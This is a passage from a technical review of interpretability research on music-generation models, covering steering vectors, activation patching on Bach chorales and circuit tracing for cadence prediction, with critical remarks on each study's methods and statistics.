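Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, computed steering vectors for MusicGen by taking the difference between its mean activations on contrasting sets of text prompts, such as fast and slow tempo or bright and dark timbre. They varied the strength of the vectors and the layers where they added them, and report that the vectors change a trait gradually while preserving overall audio quality. But prompts for fast music may also evoke loud or electronic music, and the tempo vector would then include those traits.

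Side effects are easier to measure in symbolic music because a program can count pitches and note lengths exactly. In *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) steered the Multitrack Music Transformer, the orchestral model whose attention Dong and colleagues had studied. They compared 1,280 passages from the highest-pitched fifth of the training collection with 1,280 from the lowest-pitched fifth, and did the same for note length. They then added a different vector at each layer, with strengths from −2 to 2.

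Unsteered pieces had an average pitch of 65.7 (in MIDI numbers, where 60 is middle C). The average rose to 81.2 at the highest steering strength and fell to 36.7 at the lowest. Average note length was 7.5 of the model's time units without steering, and steering could raise it to 38.1 or lower it to 3.1.

To check whether steering damaged the music, Prokopiou and colleagues measured how evenly each piece used the twelve pitch classes, how many of its notes fitted a single scale, and how similar the rhythm was from bar to bar. They then added up the deviations from the training music's averages. They say that music with a total of 3 or less sounds coherent to listeners and that music with a total of about 10 resembles random notes, but they report no listening test. At the strongest steering, the total was 2.01 for raising the pitch and 0.25 for lowering it.

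To test whether steering could overcome a strong context, they also gave the model 16 beats of unusually high- or low-pitched music and steered the continuation in the opposite direction. The pitch moved the intended way in 93.4% of cases, by an average of 31.7 semitones. The size of the shift is much better evidence than the success rate, which is weak on its own because a continuation can drift back to normal without steering. In a later experiment on the same model, unsteered continuations of low openings rose from an average of 49.4 to 57.7.

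The vectors for pitch and note length overlap. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, had an average size of 0.49 across layers and peaked at 0.81. Changing one attribute should therefore tend to change the other, but the study does not report how note length changes when only the pitch vector is active. For steering both at once, the researchers removed the overlap with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation:

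v_d′ = v_d − [(v_d · v_p) / ‖v_p‖²] v_p

If the pitch vector v_p is (2, 0) and the length vector v_d is (1, 1), the corrected length vector is (0, 1). With this correction, both attributes moved as intended in 88.5% of pieces, compared with 85.2% when the researchers added the original vectors. The comparison used 1,600 pieces and four methods. If each method had 400 pieces, a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

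### Adjusting the strength during a piece

Building up an effect gradually is awkward with a top-k autoencoder, which discards all but the strongest features. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, trained autoencoders on the same orchestral model, added a vector to the feature scores at layer 10, kept the 128 highest scores and decoded the result. When they slowly increased the vector's strength, the target features at first fell outside the top 128 and had no effect, then switched on abruptly.

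The researchers' solution resembles a thermostat. At each step t, a controller measures the gap e(t) between how active the target features should be and how active they are, and sets the strength λ:

λ(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i × (sum of earlier gaps) + K_d [e(t) − e(t−1)]

The constants K set the weight of each term. The sum has the most effect, because a persistent gap keeps raising the strength until the features pass the cutoff.

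Across 40 pieces, the controller raised the average pitch from 68.8 to 72.7 with an average strength of 1.15, while a fixed strength of 3 raised it to 72.3. The Fréchet Music Distance, which measures how much a set of pieces differs from a reference collection, was 382 without steering, 462 with the controller, and 488 with the fixed strength.

Lengthening the notes also clearly affected harmony. The share of notes fitting a single scale fell from 94.1% to 84.7% with the controller, but only to 92.4% with a fixed strength of 3. A fixed strength of 1 produced longer notes than the controller and kept that share at 91.3%, so a well-chosen fixed strength worked better for this attribute. Even a fixed strength of 0.5 lengthened the notes noticeably, which is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that the effect vanishes below 1.

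The quality score is also unreliable here. In the pitch experiment, unsteered pieces scored 1.73, worse than the 0.45 for steered pieces. This version of the score penalises only drops in scale and rhythm consistency, so a piece that repeated one note throughout in a steady rhythm would score 2.97, just inside the earlier study's range for coherent music. Prokopiou and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no listening test.

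### Steering towards a composer

In *Composer Vector*, Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2026) steered two models that write ABC text, NotaGen and ChatMusician, towards the styles of 11 composers. For each composer, they combined text prompts with real scores and averaged the model's states at the last token. They added this average to the state at one late layer and rescaled the result to the state's original length. They did not steer at bar lines or other formatting tokens. They tried steering strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8.

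A separate classifier, 89% accurate on real pieces, estimated the probability of each composer from the generated music. Adding Beethoven's vector when NotaGen was prompted for Haydn raised the probability of Beethoven from 26.3% to 34.2%. Adding Bach's vector when ChatMusician was prompted for Beethoven raised the probability of Bach from 25.9% to 54.3%. The reported share of prompt and vector pairs in which the probability rose is 97.5% for NotaGen and 84.3% for ChatMusician, but the study's tables show rises in 106 and 92 of the 121 pairs, or 88% and 76%.

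Naming the composer in the prompt sometimes worked better than steering. For NotaGen, the probability of Bach was 48.4% with a Bach prompt and no steering, but no more than 35% when Bach's vector was combined with another composer's prompt. Steering worked better for Ravel, whose probability was 7.3% with his prompt alone and at least 10% when his vector was combined with any other composer's prompt. ChatMusician's results are harder to trust because the classifier put the probability of Bach at 71% when the prompt asked for Schubert. Either the model didn't follow the prompt or the classifier misidentified its output.

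Each composer's vector is also a plain average, so it includes everything that the model's states for classical scores have in common. Adding the vector for Bach or Chopin may therefore make the music more typical of the classical repertoire in general. Adding the average over all 11 composers would be a useful control, and subtracting that average from each composer's vector would isolate what is specific to the composer. Jiang and colleagues also found that similarity to the target composer rose, but they did not ask listeners about style or quality.

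### Adding instruments to recorded music

Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024), in *SMITIN*, turned their probes of MusicGen's attention heads into controls. They changed each head's output z before the layer combined the heads:

z′ = z + α w σ θ

Here θ contains the probe's weights, σ is the typical spread of its scores, and w is larger for heads whose probes are more accurate. The system checks the 16 best probes every five steps, stops steering once they detect the instrument, and resumes if the instrument disappears.

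In one test, MusicGen continued three-second clips that lacked drums, bass, guitar or piano, and the aim was to add the missing instrument. The success rate is the share of time the probes detected that instrument. Similarity measures how well the continuation preserves the character of the original clip.

| Method | Success rate | Similarity to the clip |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.4% | 0.916 |
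| Text prompt to add the instrument | 12.8% | 0.900 |
| Constant steering | 49.9% | 0.896 |
| Self-monitored steering | 23.3% | 0.913 |

The success rate relies on the same kind of probes that supply the steering vectors, so steering could raise it without adding an audible instrument. Koo and colleagues checked the measure against human listeners and found an average rank correlation of 0.48 for continuations. Agreement was weakest for piano (0.32), which also had the highest success rate under constant steering (85.2%), so some of those piano successes may be inaudible.

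Listeners rated the overall quality of the continuations at 3.35 out of 5 without steering, 3.28 with constant steering and 3.34 with self-monitoring, and these differences were within the margin of error. When MusicGen generated music from a text description instead, self-monitored steering at the standard strength had a success rate of 29.7%, about the same as asking for the instrument in the prompt (30.8%). Doubling the strength raised the rate to 39.5%. Steering to add three instruments at once succeeded in only 1.2% of clips, compared with 0.4% for prompting.

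Few of these studies measure whether a vector changes anything besides its target concept. *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* measures this for Stable Audio Open, using vectors taken from probe weights for instruments, vocals and genres. Each vector mostly affected its own concept, but the study used probes to measure the effects.

### Notes, chords and scales

Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, wanted control over music theory itself. Their method also starts from a trained classifier, but it takes the direction from the classifier's gradients. If g_i is the gradient for example i, they compute

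M = (1/n) Σ g_i g_iᵀ

The main eigenvector of M is the direction in which small changes to the state affect the classifier's output most. The method then stretches the states along the important directions, trains the classifier again and repeats this 15 times.

Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on SynTheory's synthetic clips and steered the large version of MusicGen. Steering every layer at every step damaged the sound, so they favoured layers with accurate classifiers and steered at a random 30% of steps. They tested strengths from 0.15 to 0.60 and used separate classifiers to check how often the output had the requested property.

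| Property | Chance | Prompt only | Weakest steering | Strongest steering | Prompt and strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 8.3% | 43.6% | 23.1% | 82.4% | 95.2% |
| Interval | 8.3% | 10.4% | 12.1% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Chord quality | 25.0% | 26.7% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| Scale | 14.3% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 23.0% |
| Chord progression | 5.3% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
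| Time signature | 12.5% | 13.9% | 17.2% | 24.5% | 26.7% |

The study's main result is that note accuracy rose from 23% with the weakest steering to 82% with the strongest. A prompt alone reaches 44%, so the strongest steering improves on prompting by 38 percentage points, about two-thirds of the reported 59-point gain. The improvement over prompting also appears in an independent check, which found the requested note loudest in 66% of clips with the strongest steering and 36% with a prompt.

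Steering affects scales and chord quality much less. This fits the earlier argument about linear probes, since a list of sounding notes has a direction for "more G" but no single direction that makes every chord major. If MusicGen represents chords in a similar way, adding one fixed vector cannot change their quality much.

Stronger steering moved the sound further from ordinary MusicGen output, especially for tempo and time signatures. Steering two properties at once did more damage. The CLAP score, which measures how well the music matches its text description, fell from 0.33 without steering to about 0.13 when notes or intervals were steered most strongly alongside another property. Twelve listeners rated single-property steering higher than no steering (73 against 57 for notes), but they gave one score for sound quality and control together, so better control could hide a loss of quality.

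### Prompts, fine-tuning and autoencoders

The music studies mostly compare steering with prompting rather than with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues note that even efficient forms of fine-tuning can take tens to hundreds of hours of processor time for each new control. Steering takes fewer resources to set up, and Koo and colleagues got reasonable results even when they trained their probes on about a minute of music.

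*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on language, using 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. A steered model had to follow an unrelated instruction while including the concept. Another language model gave the result separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made it zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

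| Method | Detecting the concept (1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference of means steered better than autoencoder features but far worse than prompting. The probe detected concepts almost as well as difference of means but steered less than half as well, which would be expected if its weights include corrections that help only with detection. For every steering method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

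Part of the autoencoders' poor score comes from badly labelled features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching them to users' tags on forum posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. These features steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage, better suited to research than to products.

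These rankings may not carry over to music. Prompting is hard to beat in a model trained to follow instructions, but the Multitrack Music Transformer doesn't take text, and MusicGen mostly fails when asked for a particular scale or interval. In *Closing the Loop*, difference of means moved pitch much further than an autoencoder did, but with much worse quality scores, so the results don't show which method would give better quality for the same change in pitch.

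### What successful steering proves

Steering is an experiment, so unlike a probe, it can show that a direction influences the output. It does so if adding the vector reliably raises the pitch, for example, and adding random vectors of the same length does not. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that steering also tests a feature's label, since steering with the feature should not produce the labelled effect if the label fits one dataset only by coincidence.

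But the model may not use that direction when it generates music on its own. Suppose a neuron in a late layer raises the pitch whenever one number in the state exceeds 10, and that number never goes above 3 in real music. Steering that number to 12 would produce high notes through a neuron that plays no part in ordinary pieces.

The strength therefore matters for interpretation as well as for sound quality. With a difference of means at one layer, α = 1 moves the state of an average low passage to that of an average high one, which is a plausible state for the model. Adding vectors at all twelve layers could make the total change several times the natural difference by the last layer, even with α = 1, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. Researchers could check this by comparing the steered states with those from real high passages.

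Researchers could also remove the pitch direction to test whether the model normally relies on it, using random directions as a comparison, as in the probing experiments. Prokopiou and colleagues steer pitch up and down but do not run this test. They find that note length is easiest to separate at layer 2, but steering it works best at layers 8 to 11, so the layer where information is clearest is not necessarily where it has the most influence.

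Researchers can also replace the whole state with one recorded from a different piece, so the inserted state is one the model actually produces. They can use these replacements to find which states determine a cadence.

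## Swapping internal states to find where a cadence is decided

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies an internal state from one run of a model into a run on a different input, and tests whether the output changes to match the first run's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over ablation in most situations. Zeroing a state, which is one form of ablation, removes everything the state holds, such as the key, the metre and the loudness, whereas a patch changes only what differs between the two inputs.

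To find where a model decides how to resolve a dominant chord, a researcher could proceed like this:

1. Choose a passage in C major that stops on the dominant, G–B–D, and make a copy in which the B is a B flat.
2. Run the model on the edited copy and save its internal states.
3. Run the model on the original, but overwrite one state, such as the one at the last token after layer 8, with the saved state from the edited run. The later layers continue from there.
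4. Check whether the music now continues as it does after the edited copy.
5. Repeat the swap at other layers and positions.

Patching can only find parts of the model that treat the two inputs differently, so the choice of pair determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds the parts that handle the language. In music, a researcher might transpose a passage to study the key, or shift it by a beat to study the metre. Pairs that differ in only one respect are harder to build in music than in text, because changing one note can alter the chord, the melody and the implied key at once.

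The direction of the copy affects which heads a swap finds. Suppose a model moves to the tonic only if one head detects a dominant chord and another detects the end of a phrase, and the edited input switches off both. Copying either head's output from the edited run into the original run (noising) breaks the cadence, so noising finds both heads. Copying one head's output from the original run into the edited run (denoising) does not restore the cadence, because the other head is still off. If either head were enough by itself, denoising would find both and noising would find neither.

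### Scoring the swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, score such experiments by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The researcher starts with a hypothesis about what each state stands for, which predicts the output after every swap:

IIA = swaps where the output matches the prediction / all swaps

One example is a tiny network that determines whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It computes h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It is correct for all four possible input pairs. The hypothesis is that h₁ represents p and h₂ represents q.

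When both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, so the answer is yes. If h₁ is replaced with its value from a run with p = 1 and q = 0, the hypothesis predicts no change, because p is 1 in both runs. But h₁ falls to 0.45, which lowers the sum to 1.00 and changes the answer to no. The prediction fails in 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%, even though the network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs.

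Music needs an extra rule for deciding whether a continuation "matches", because a continuation consists of many notes. In *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham look only at the first generated note. They count it as a success if it belongs only to the chord that follows the edited version, and as a failure if it belongs only to the chord that follows the original. They exclude all other cases.

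Suppose the original resolves to C–E–G and the edited version to A–C–E. A patched continuation counts as a success only if it begins with A and as a failure only if it begins with G. If four of twelve continuations begin with C, two with E, one with D, two with G and three with A, the IIA is 3/5, or 60%, and the seven that begin with C, E or D don't count. If the two that begin with G began with C instead, the IIA would rise to 100% with no more successes. The number of continuations that count is as important as the score, and the study doesn't report it.

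### Instruments and genres in MusicGen

In *Exploring the inner mechanisms of large generative music models* (2024), Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues were among the first to try these methods on generated audio. They filled a fixed template with a mood, genre, instrument and tempo, and had MusicGen generate four seconds of music from each prompt. The study covers four instruments and six genres, with 100 prompts for each.

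They began with the DecoderLens, which Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, developed for models with separate encoder and decoder networks. Whereas the logit lens applies a single output matrix to an intermediate state, the DecoderLens gives the state of encoder layer i to the whole decoder:

output at layer i = Decoder(f(Encoder_i(input)))

Here f is the normalisation that usually follows the last encoder layer. The result is a complete output, which is much easier to interpret than a list of scores. On logic puzzles, for example, Langedijk and colleagues found that early layers sometimes solved each part of a formula separately, without accounting for how the parts interacted.

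Vélez Vásquez and colleagues passed the state after each of the small MusicGen model's 24 layers through EnCodec, the network that turns MusicGen's audio tokens into sound. They then ran the resulting audio through a classifier with 527 labels. Instruments stayed about equally recognisable up to layer 19 and became clearer over the last four layers. Most genres hardly changed until the final layer, but electronic dance music scored high throughout and declined near the end.

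One possible reason is that MusicGen's training data contains a lot of dance music. But the intermediate outputs often sounded distorted and disorganised, and a classifier may label distorted audio as electronic music. The final layer's states were also very different from the others, and EnCodec was trained only to decode music from the end of the process. The lens results may therefore reflect this mismatch more than how MusicGen builds up a genre.

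Their second experiment was a form of patching. While MusicGen processed a guitar prompt, they replaced the output of one component with that component's average output over 100 piano prompts. They did this for the MLP, the self-attention and the cross-attention (which reads the text prompt) in every layer, or 72 components in the small model. In a variant, they subtracted the guitar average and added the piano average, which is the same as steering one component with a difference of means. The score was

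effect = ln(guitar odds before / after) − ln(piano odds before / after)

If the odds of guitar fall from 4 to 1 and those of piano rise from 0.05 to 0.1, the effect is 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08. Two-thirds of this effect comes from the drop in the odds of guitar.

Replacing MLP outputs had positive effects throughout the network, while replacing attention outputs mostly had negative ones. But almost all of the benefit came from weakening the original concept, and Vélez Vásquez and colleagues describe their attempts to insert a new one as unsuccessful in all three model sizes. The interventions also changed much more of the sound than the two target labels describe.

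A weaker guitar sound is poor evidence that a component represents the guitar, because nearly any damage to the audio could weaken it. An average over 100 different pieces may also be a state that MusicGen never produces, which loses one of the main advantages of patching. Inserting states from unrelated prompts would have shown how much of the effect came from disruption alone. The researchers used the classifier for all their scores, which they acknowledge adds noise.

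### One note in a Bach chorale

Silberschein and colleagues had a much cleaner contrast. They studied the transformer Aria. *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance* (2025) reports that Aria learned from about 60,000 hours of solo piano music and that its tokenizer discards any key or time signature in the file. Aria therefore can't copy the key from a header.

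The researchers used the analysis program music21 to find cadences in Bach's chorales. They cut each chorale off at the end of the V chord and lowered the third of that chord by a semitone, turning a major V into a minor v. This gave 184 pairs from chorales in major keys and 91 from chorales in minor keys. Aria continued every version three times with different random seeds.

In major keys, the share of continuations that resolved to the tonic chord fell from 87.5% to 51.4%. Many of the others went to vi. In minor keys, the share that resolved to the minor tonic also fell substantially, from about 60%.

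The edit lowers the leading note, the note a semitone below the tonic, whose upward pull is a large part of why V sounds unfinished. But in C major, the resulting B flat is also outside the key, and an unexpected note might disturb the model whatever its role in the chord. The minor chorales help to separate these explanations. In C minor, B flat belongs to the key signature and B natural is the altered note, yet the edit still made the tonic less common, which suggests that the leading note itself matters. Lowering the fifth of the chord instead would provide a further check, because it adds a foreign note in both modes and leaves the leading note in place.

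Half of the major continuations still reached the tonic, so Aria evidently doesn't depend on the last chord alone. The preceding phrases may establish the key firmly enough to outweigh one wrong note.

### What a patch at the last token can locate

In the patching experiment, Silberschein and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token of the edited version into the original, one layer at a time. Patching layers 0 to 5 had little effect. The effect grew from around layer 6 through the later layers. They conclude that harmonic computation develops progressively and isn't present from the start.

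The position of the patch provides a simpler explanation. Aria writes each note as three tokens, for pitch, onset and duration, so the prompt normally ends with a duration, and the two versions differ only in an earlier pitch token. Before the first layer, the state at the last token is identical in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. After the last layer, that state alone determines the next token, so copying it must reproduce the edited version's prediction. The curve would have to rise from one end to the other in any model whose response depends on the edited note.

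The rise begins at about layer 6, so by then some information about the lowered note has reached the last token and can influence the next note. But the model might have detected the minor chord in layer 2, at the lowered note's position, and only moved the result to the last token later. To find out, one could patch the lowered note's tokens at every layer, then those of the chord's other notes, and plot the results on a grid of layers and positions. If patching the lowered note redirected the cadence at layer 2 but not at layer 8, the information must have moved to other positions between those layers.

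Patching one place at a time also leaves out interactions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that single patches generally can't establish whether a head would still have the same effect if an earlier head changed. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they tested for was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched two places together. The problem may still be small in practice. In a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Nobody has made the equivalent measurement for a cadence.

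### The same method on time series

In patching studies of models for numerical time series, where a decision appears to be made depends strongly on the experiment's design. Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, used a three-layer transformer that identifies nine speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. They copied attention outputs from the model's run on a correctly classified recording into its run on a misclassified one by the same speaker.

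Patching all heads in the first layer raised the probability of the correct speaker by 0.89, and patching later layers had slightly less effect. Aria showed the opposite pattern, but here the patch covered every moment of the recording, so an early patch could already supply most of the information needed to identify the speaker. The two recordings also differed in many ways, whereas the chorales in each pair differed by one note.

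The effects weren't additive either. Patching the first layer's eight heads one by one gave increases that sum to 3.40, far more than the 0.89 from patching them all together. The heads must therefore largely duplicate one another. Within the strongest head, however, the effects of patching single moments sum to 0.43, less than the 0.68 from patching the whole head. In a second pair of recordings, a different head was the strongest and raised the probability by only 0.19. With just two pairs, it is hard to say which heads matter in general.

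In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) encountered the same bias towards later components that affects the Aria curve. They scrambled the input of a forecasting model and restored either the attention output or the MLP output in its first layer. Restoring the MLP output helped more on seven of eight datasets, but they discount this result because the restored MLP output had been computed from the clean attention output. A model can also rely on a component that its task barely requires. When they removed attention from a trained model, its forecasting error rose by 14.4%, but a model trained without attention from the beginning was only 2.0% worse than the full one.

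The chorale study also lacks control patches like those in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). In one forecasting model, patches from matching series reduced the error from 0.278 to 0.257, while patches from random series increased it to 0.315. Shuffled patches reduced it to 0.268, nearly half the improvement from matching patches. For Aria, a comparable control would be a state from the unedited V chord of another chorale. If that also redirected the cadence, the lowered note would explain little of the effect.

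### Mode before key

To see what harmonic information Aria holds, Silberschein and colleagues trained linear probes on the state at the last token of each bar, using 3,176 bars. The probe for mode (major or minor) had an accuracy near 50% in the early layers and peaked at 82.1% around layers 8 and 9. The probe for key improved later, from about layer 10, and reached 65.5% at layer 15. The key probe had 18 options because the other six keys don't occur in the collection.

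The researchers see a hierarchy in which the model works out the mode first and then the specific key. This order is surprising because the key signature is easier than the mode to identify by counting pitches. The last token of a bar may not hold the key signature in a readable form until the later layers, even if other positions do. An 18-way probe also has far fewer examples per class than a two-way probe. The researchers warn that the classes may be unbalanced, though scores near 50% in early layers suggest this isn't a serious problem for mode.

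Mode becomes readable in roughly the layers where patching starts to work, but this overlap also doesn't connect mode to the cadence, because the two experiments concern different things. A chorale in C major, for example, is still in C major after someone lowers one note of its last chord.

Two more probes tested which keys Aria treats as similar. One grouped relative keys, such as C major and A minor, and the other grouped parallel keys, such as C major and C minor. The last column shows accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0% and a perfect probe scores 100%.

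| Probe | Classes | Random guessing | Best accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single keys | 18 | 5.6% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| Relative keys grouped | 9 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| Parallel keys grouped | 12 | 8.3% | 65.3% | 62.1% |

Different chance levels therefore explain very little of the gap. The comparison is still uneven because grouping relative keys makes nine pairs, while grouping parallel keys makes only six and leaves six keys unpaired. The 18-way probe's errors are more direct evidence, since it mostly confused relative keys, such as F major with D minor, and separated parallel keys more cleanly.

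This geometry mirrors music theory, as Silberschein and colleagues write, but a simple count of pitches would produce the same confusions because relative keys share their notes. The study reports no probe on pitch counts and none on an untrained copy of Aria, so it can't show that the model represents keys as anything more than collections of notes.

### Steering towards two minor keys

Finally, the researchers used the probes to steer the model. They subtracted the probe weights for one key from those for another, scaled the difference to the state's typical length, and added it to the state at layers 11 to 15 with strength α. All the test chorales were in major keys. The last column of the table gives the Fréchet Music Distance between the continuations and Bach's chorales.

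| Steering | α | Ending of interest | Share of endings | Distance to Bach's chorales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | I | 81% | 80.27 |
| Towards relative minor | 0.15 | vi | 32% | 85.42 |
| Towards parallel minor | 0.10 | i | 57% | 106.65 |

So both vectors pushed the music towards the tonic of the intended key. Steering with the mode probe at layers 5 to 10 reduced tonic endings from 110 to 58, but the non-tonic endings were spread over many chords. We would expect a clearer result if the model's choice of resolution depended mainly on its representation of mode.

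These are best-case figures for steering, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for each vector and reported the one with the strongest harmonic effect. They apparently didn't test that strength on separate chorales, and they don't report a comparison with random vectors.

They describe the quality as well preserved, and hardly any of the steered output contained malformed notes. But steering towards the parallel minor increased the distance to the chorales by a third. Bach's fugues, a different genre, are 195.97 away from his chorales, and the increase covers nearly a quarter of the gap between the unsteered music's distance and that figure. Some of the increase may be the intended effect, since a sudden turn to the parallel minor is unusual in a chorale. No listening test checked whether the results also sounded worse.

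Parallel steering worked better with a smaller α, and adding the vector at layer 12 alone redirected 76 of 118 cases. Silberschein and colleagues attribute this to the probe results, which show that parallel keys are well separated in the model while relative keys lie close together, making steering between relative keys ambiguous.

The difference could also come from the prompts, which all stop on V. In C major that chord is G–B–D, which is also the usual dominant in C minor, so a model steered to C minor only has to complete an ordinary cadence. The dominant of A minor is E–G sharp–B, so a model steered to A minor starts from a chord that doesn't lead to its new tonic, and moving to that tonic produces a deceptive cadence. Cutting the chorales off after a chord that leads equally well to both minor keys would show whether the difference comes from Aria's internal geometry or from where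 the music stopped.

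## Tracing circuits for chord progressions and musical style

Steering shows that a direction can change the music, and patching shows roughly which layer and position matter. To claim a circuit, researchers must also identify the components that produce one behaviour and how they pass information to each other. The claim implies that the rest of the model contributes little to that behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs. An edge connects two components if one reads what the other added to the residual stream.

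The usual example of circuit tracing comes from a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 attention heads involved in the task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. They also correctly predicted that repeating Mary's name too would cause errors, and the model then preferred "John" in 23% of sentences, up from 0.7%.

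### Necessary and sufficient components

A set of components is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour with everything else switched off. The heads in GPT-2 that copy the name were not necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed all of them, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

Circuits are often better at reproducing a behaviour than at disrupting it when removed, or the reverse. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons reproduced a small language model's predictions almost exactly on average, but for some prompts, removing the circuit left the prediction largely intact. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing only 20 edges destroyed the behaviour in four models, although the circuits that could reproduce it were often large.

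### Predicting the final tonic

In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) looked for circuits in two models that write ABC text, ChatMusician (7 billion parameters) and MuPT (190 million). They chose passages that start on a tonic chord, pass through any number of other chords, and end with a dominant followed by a tonic. In ABC, chord names appear in quotation marks before the notes they accompany. One tune in A major has the chords A, Bm, E and A. The model reads everything up to the opening quotation mark of the last chord name and has to write the letter A.

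The main data are 963 passages from the Nottingham collection of folk tunes, 882 in major keys and 81 in minor keys. The researchers tested only MuPT on 98 additional passages, taken from four-part Bach chorales, because its training included music with several voices.

To measure how much one position contributes to another, they used a method that Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed for language models. At each layer, the heads together bring a vector a from an earlier position to the current one, where it becomes part of the state y. The contribution is the amount by which y shrinks without it:

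contribution = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − a‖₁)

Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of y. Suppose the state at the final position is (6, 2), the sum of (3, 1) from the tonic chord, (1, −1) from the dominant chord and (2, 2) from the final position itself.

- Without the tonic chord's part, the state is (3, 1). The sum falls from 8 to 4, so the contribution is 4.
- Without the dominant chord's part, the state is (5, 3). The sum is still 8, so the contribution is 0.
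- Without the position's own part, the state is (4, 0), so the contribution is 4.

Dividing by the total gives 50%, 0% and 50%. These percentages measure size, which may have little to do with what the model uses. If a later layer responds to the difference between the two entries, which is 4, the dominant chord supplies half of that difference even though its score is 0. The position's own part supplies none of it.

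Ferrando and Voita's method took about 5 seconds on a task that took an automated patching method 8 minutes, because it computes its scores from a single run of the model.

Yu and Xia then collected the strongest edges with Auto-Emergence, an algorithm from *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models*, which uses it to judge whether a model's answer rests on the relevant parts of a document. It works backwards from the prediction:

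1. Put all edges that enter the final position, at every layer, into a pool.
2. Move the strongest edge in the pool to the circuit.
3. Add to the pool all edges that feed this edge's source from lower layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every token in the passage belongs to the circuit.

No part of this procedure is specific to the tonic. The scores measure how states are built up, regardless of what the model predicts, and the stopping rule includes every token whether or not it matters. Ferrando and Voita found that their routes always include some general-purpose heads, which are removed only by comparison with a contrasting sentence. Yu and Xia make no such comparison, so their circuits probably include many components that process ABC notation in general.

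### What happens without the circuit

To test each circuit, Yu and Xia set the attention weights on all its edges to zero in every head. As a control, they removed the same number of edges at random and averaged the results over five draws. The margin in the table is the logit of the correct root letter minus the highest logit among the other letters from A to G. All figures are for the folk tunes.

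| | ChatMusician | MuPT |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit's share of all edges between tokens | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Correct predictions that became wrong | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| Passages where the circuit mattered more than random edges | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Loss of margin beyond the random control | 2.52 | 1.07 |

Removing random edges left the predictions almost unchanged. A prediction counts as wrong if any other token, even a punctuation mark, scores higher than the right letter, so the researchers also compared only the twelve possible chord roots. Removing the circuit again affected the predictions much more than removing random edges. MuPT was less accurate on the chorales to begin with, but removing the circuit still lowered its accuracy well below the control.

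Random edges are a weak control, however, because most edges in a long text carry very little weight, while the circuits carry about 25% and 30% of the total contribution weight, including what positions retain from themselves. Removing the strongest connections would probably disrupt any prediction. A better control would remove edges with the same total weight as the circuits.

Circuits traced for harmony may also not be specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six language tasks. With one common method, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. For a folk tune, one could trace the circuit for a melody note near the cadence and check whether removing it harms the tonic prediction as much as removing the tonic's own circuit does.

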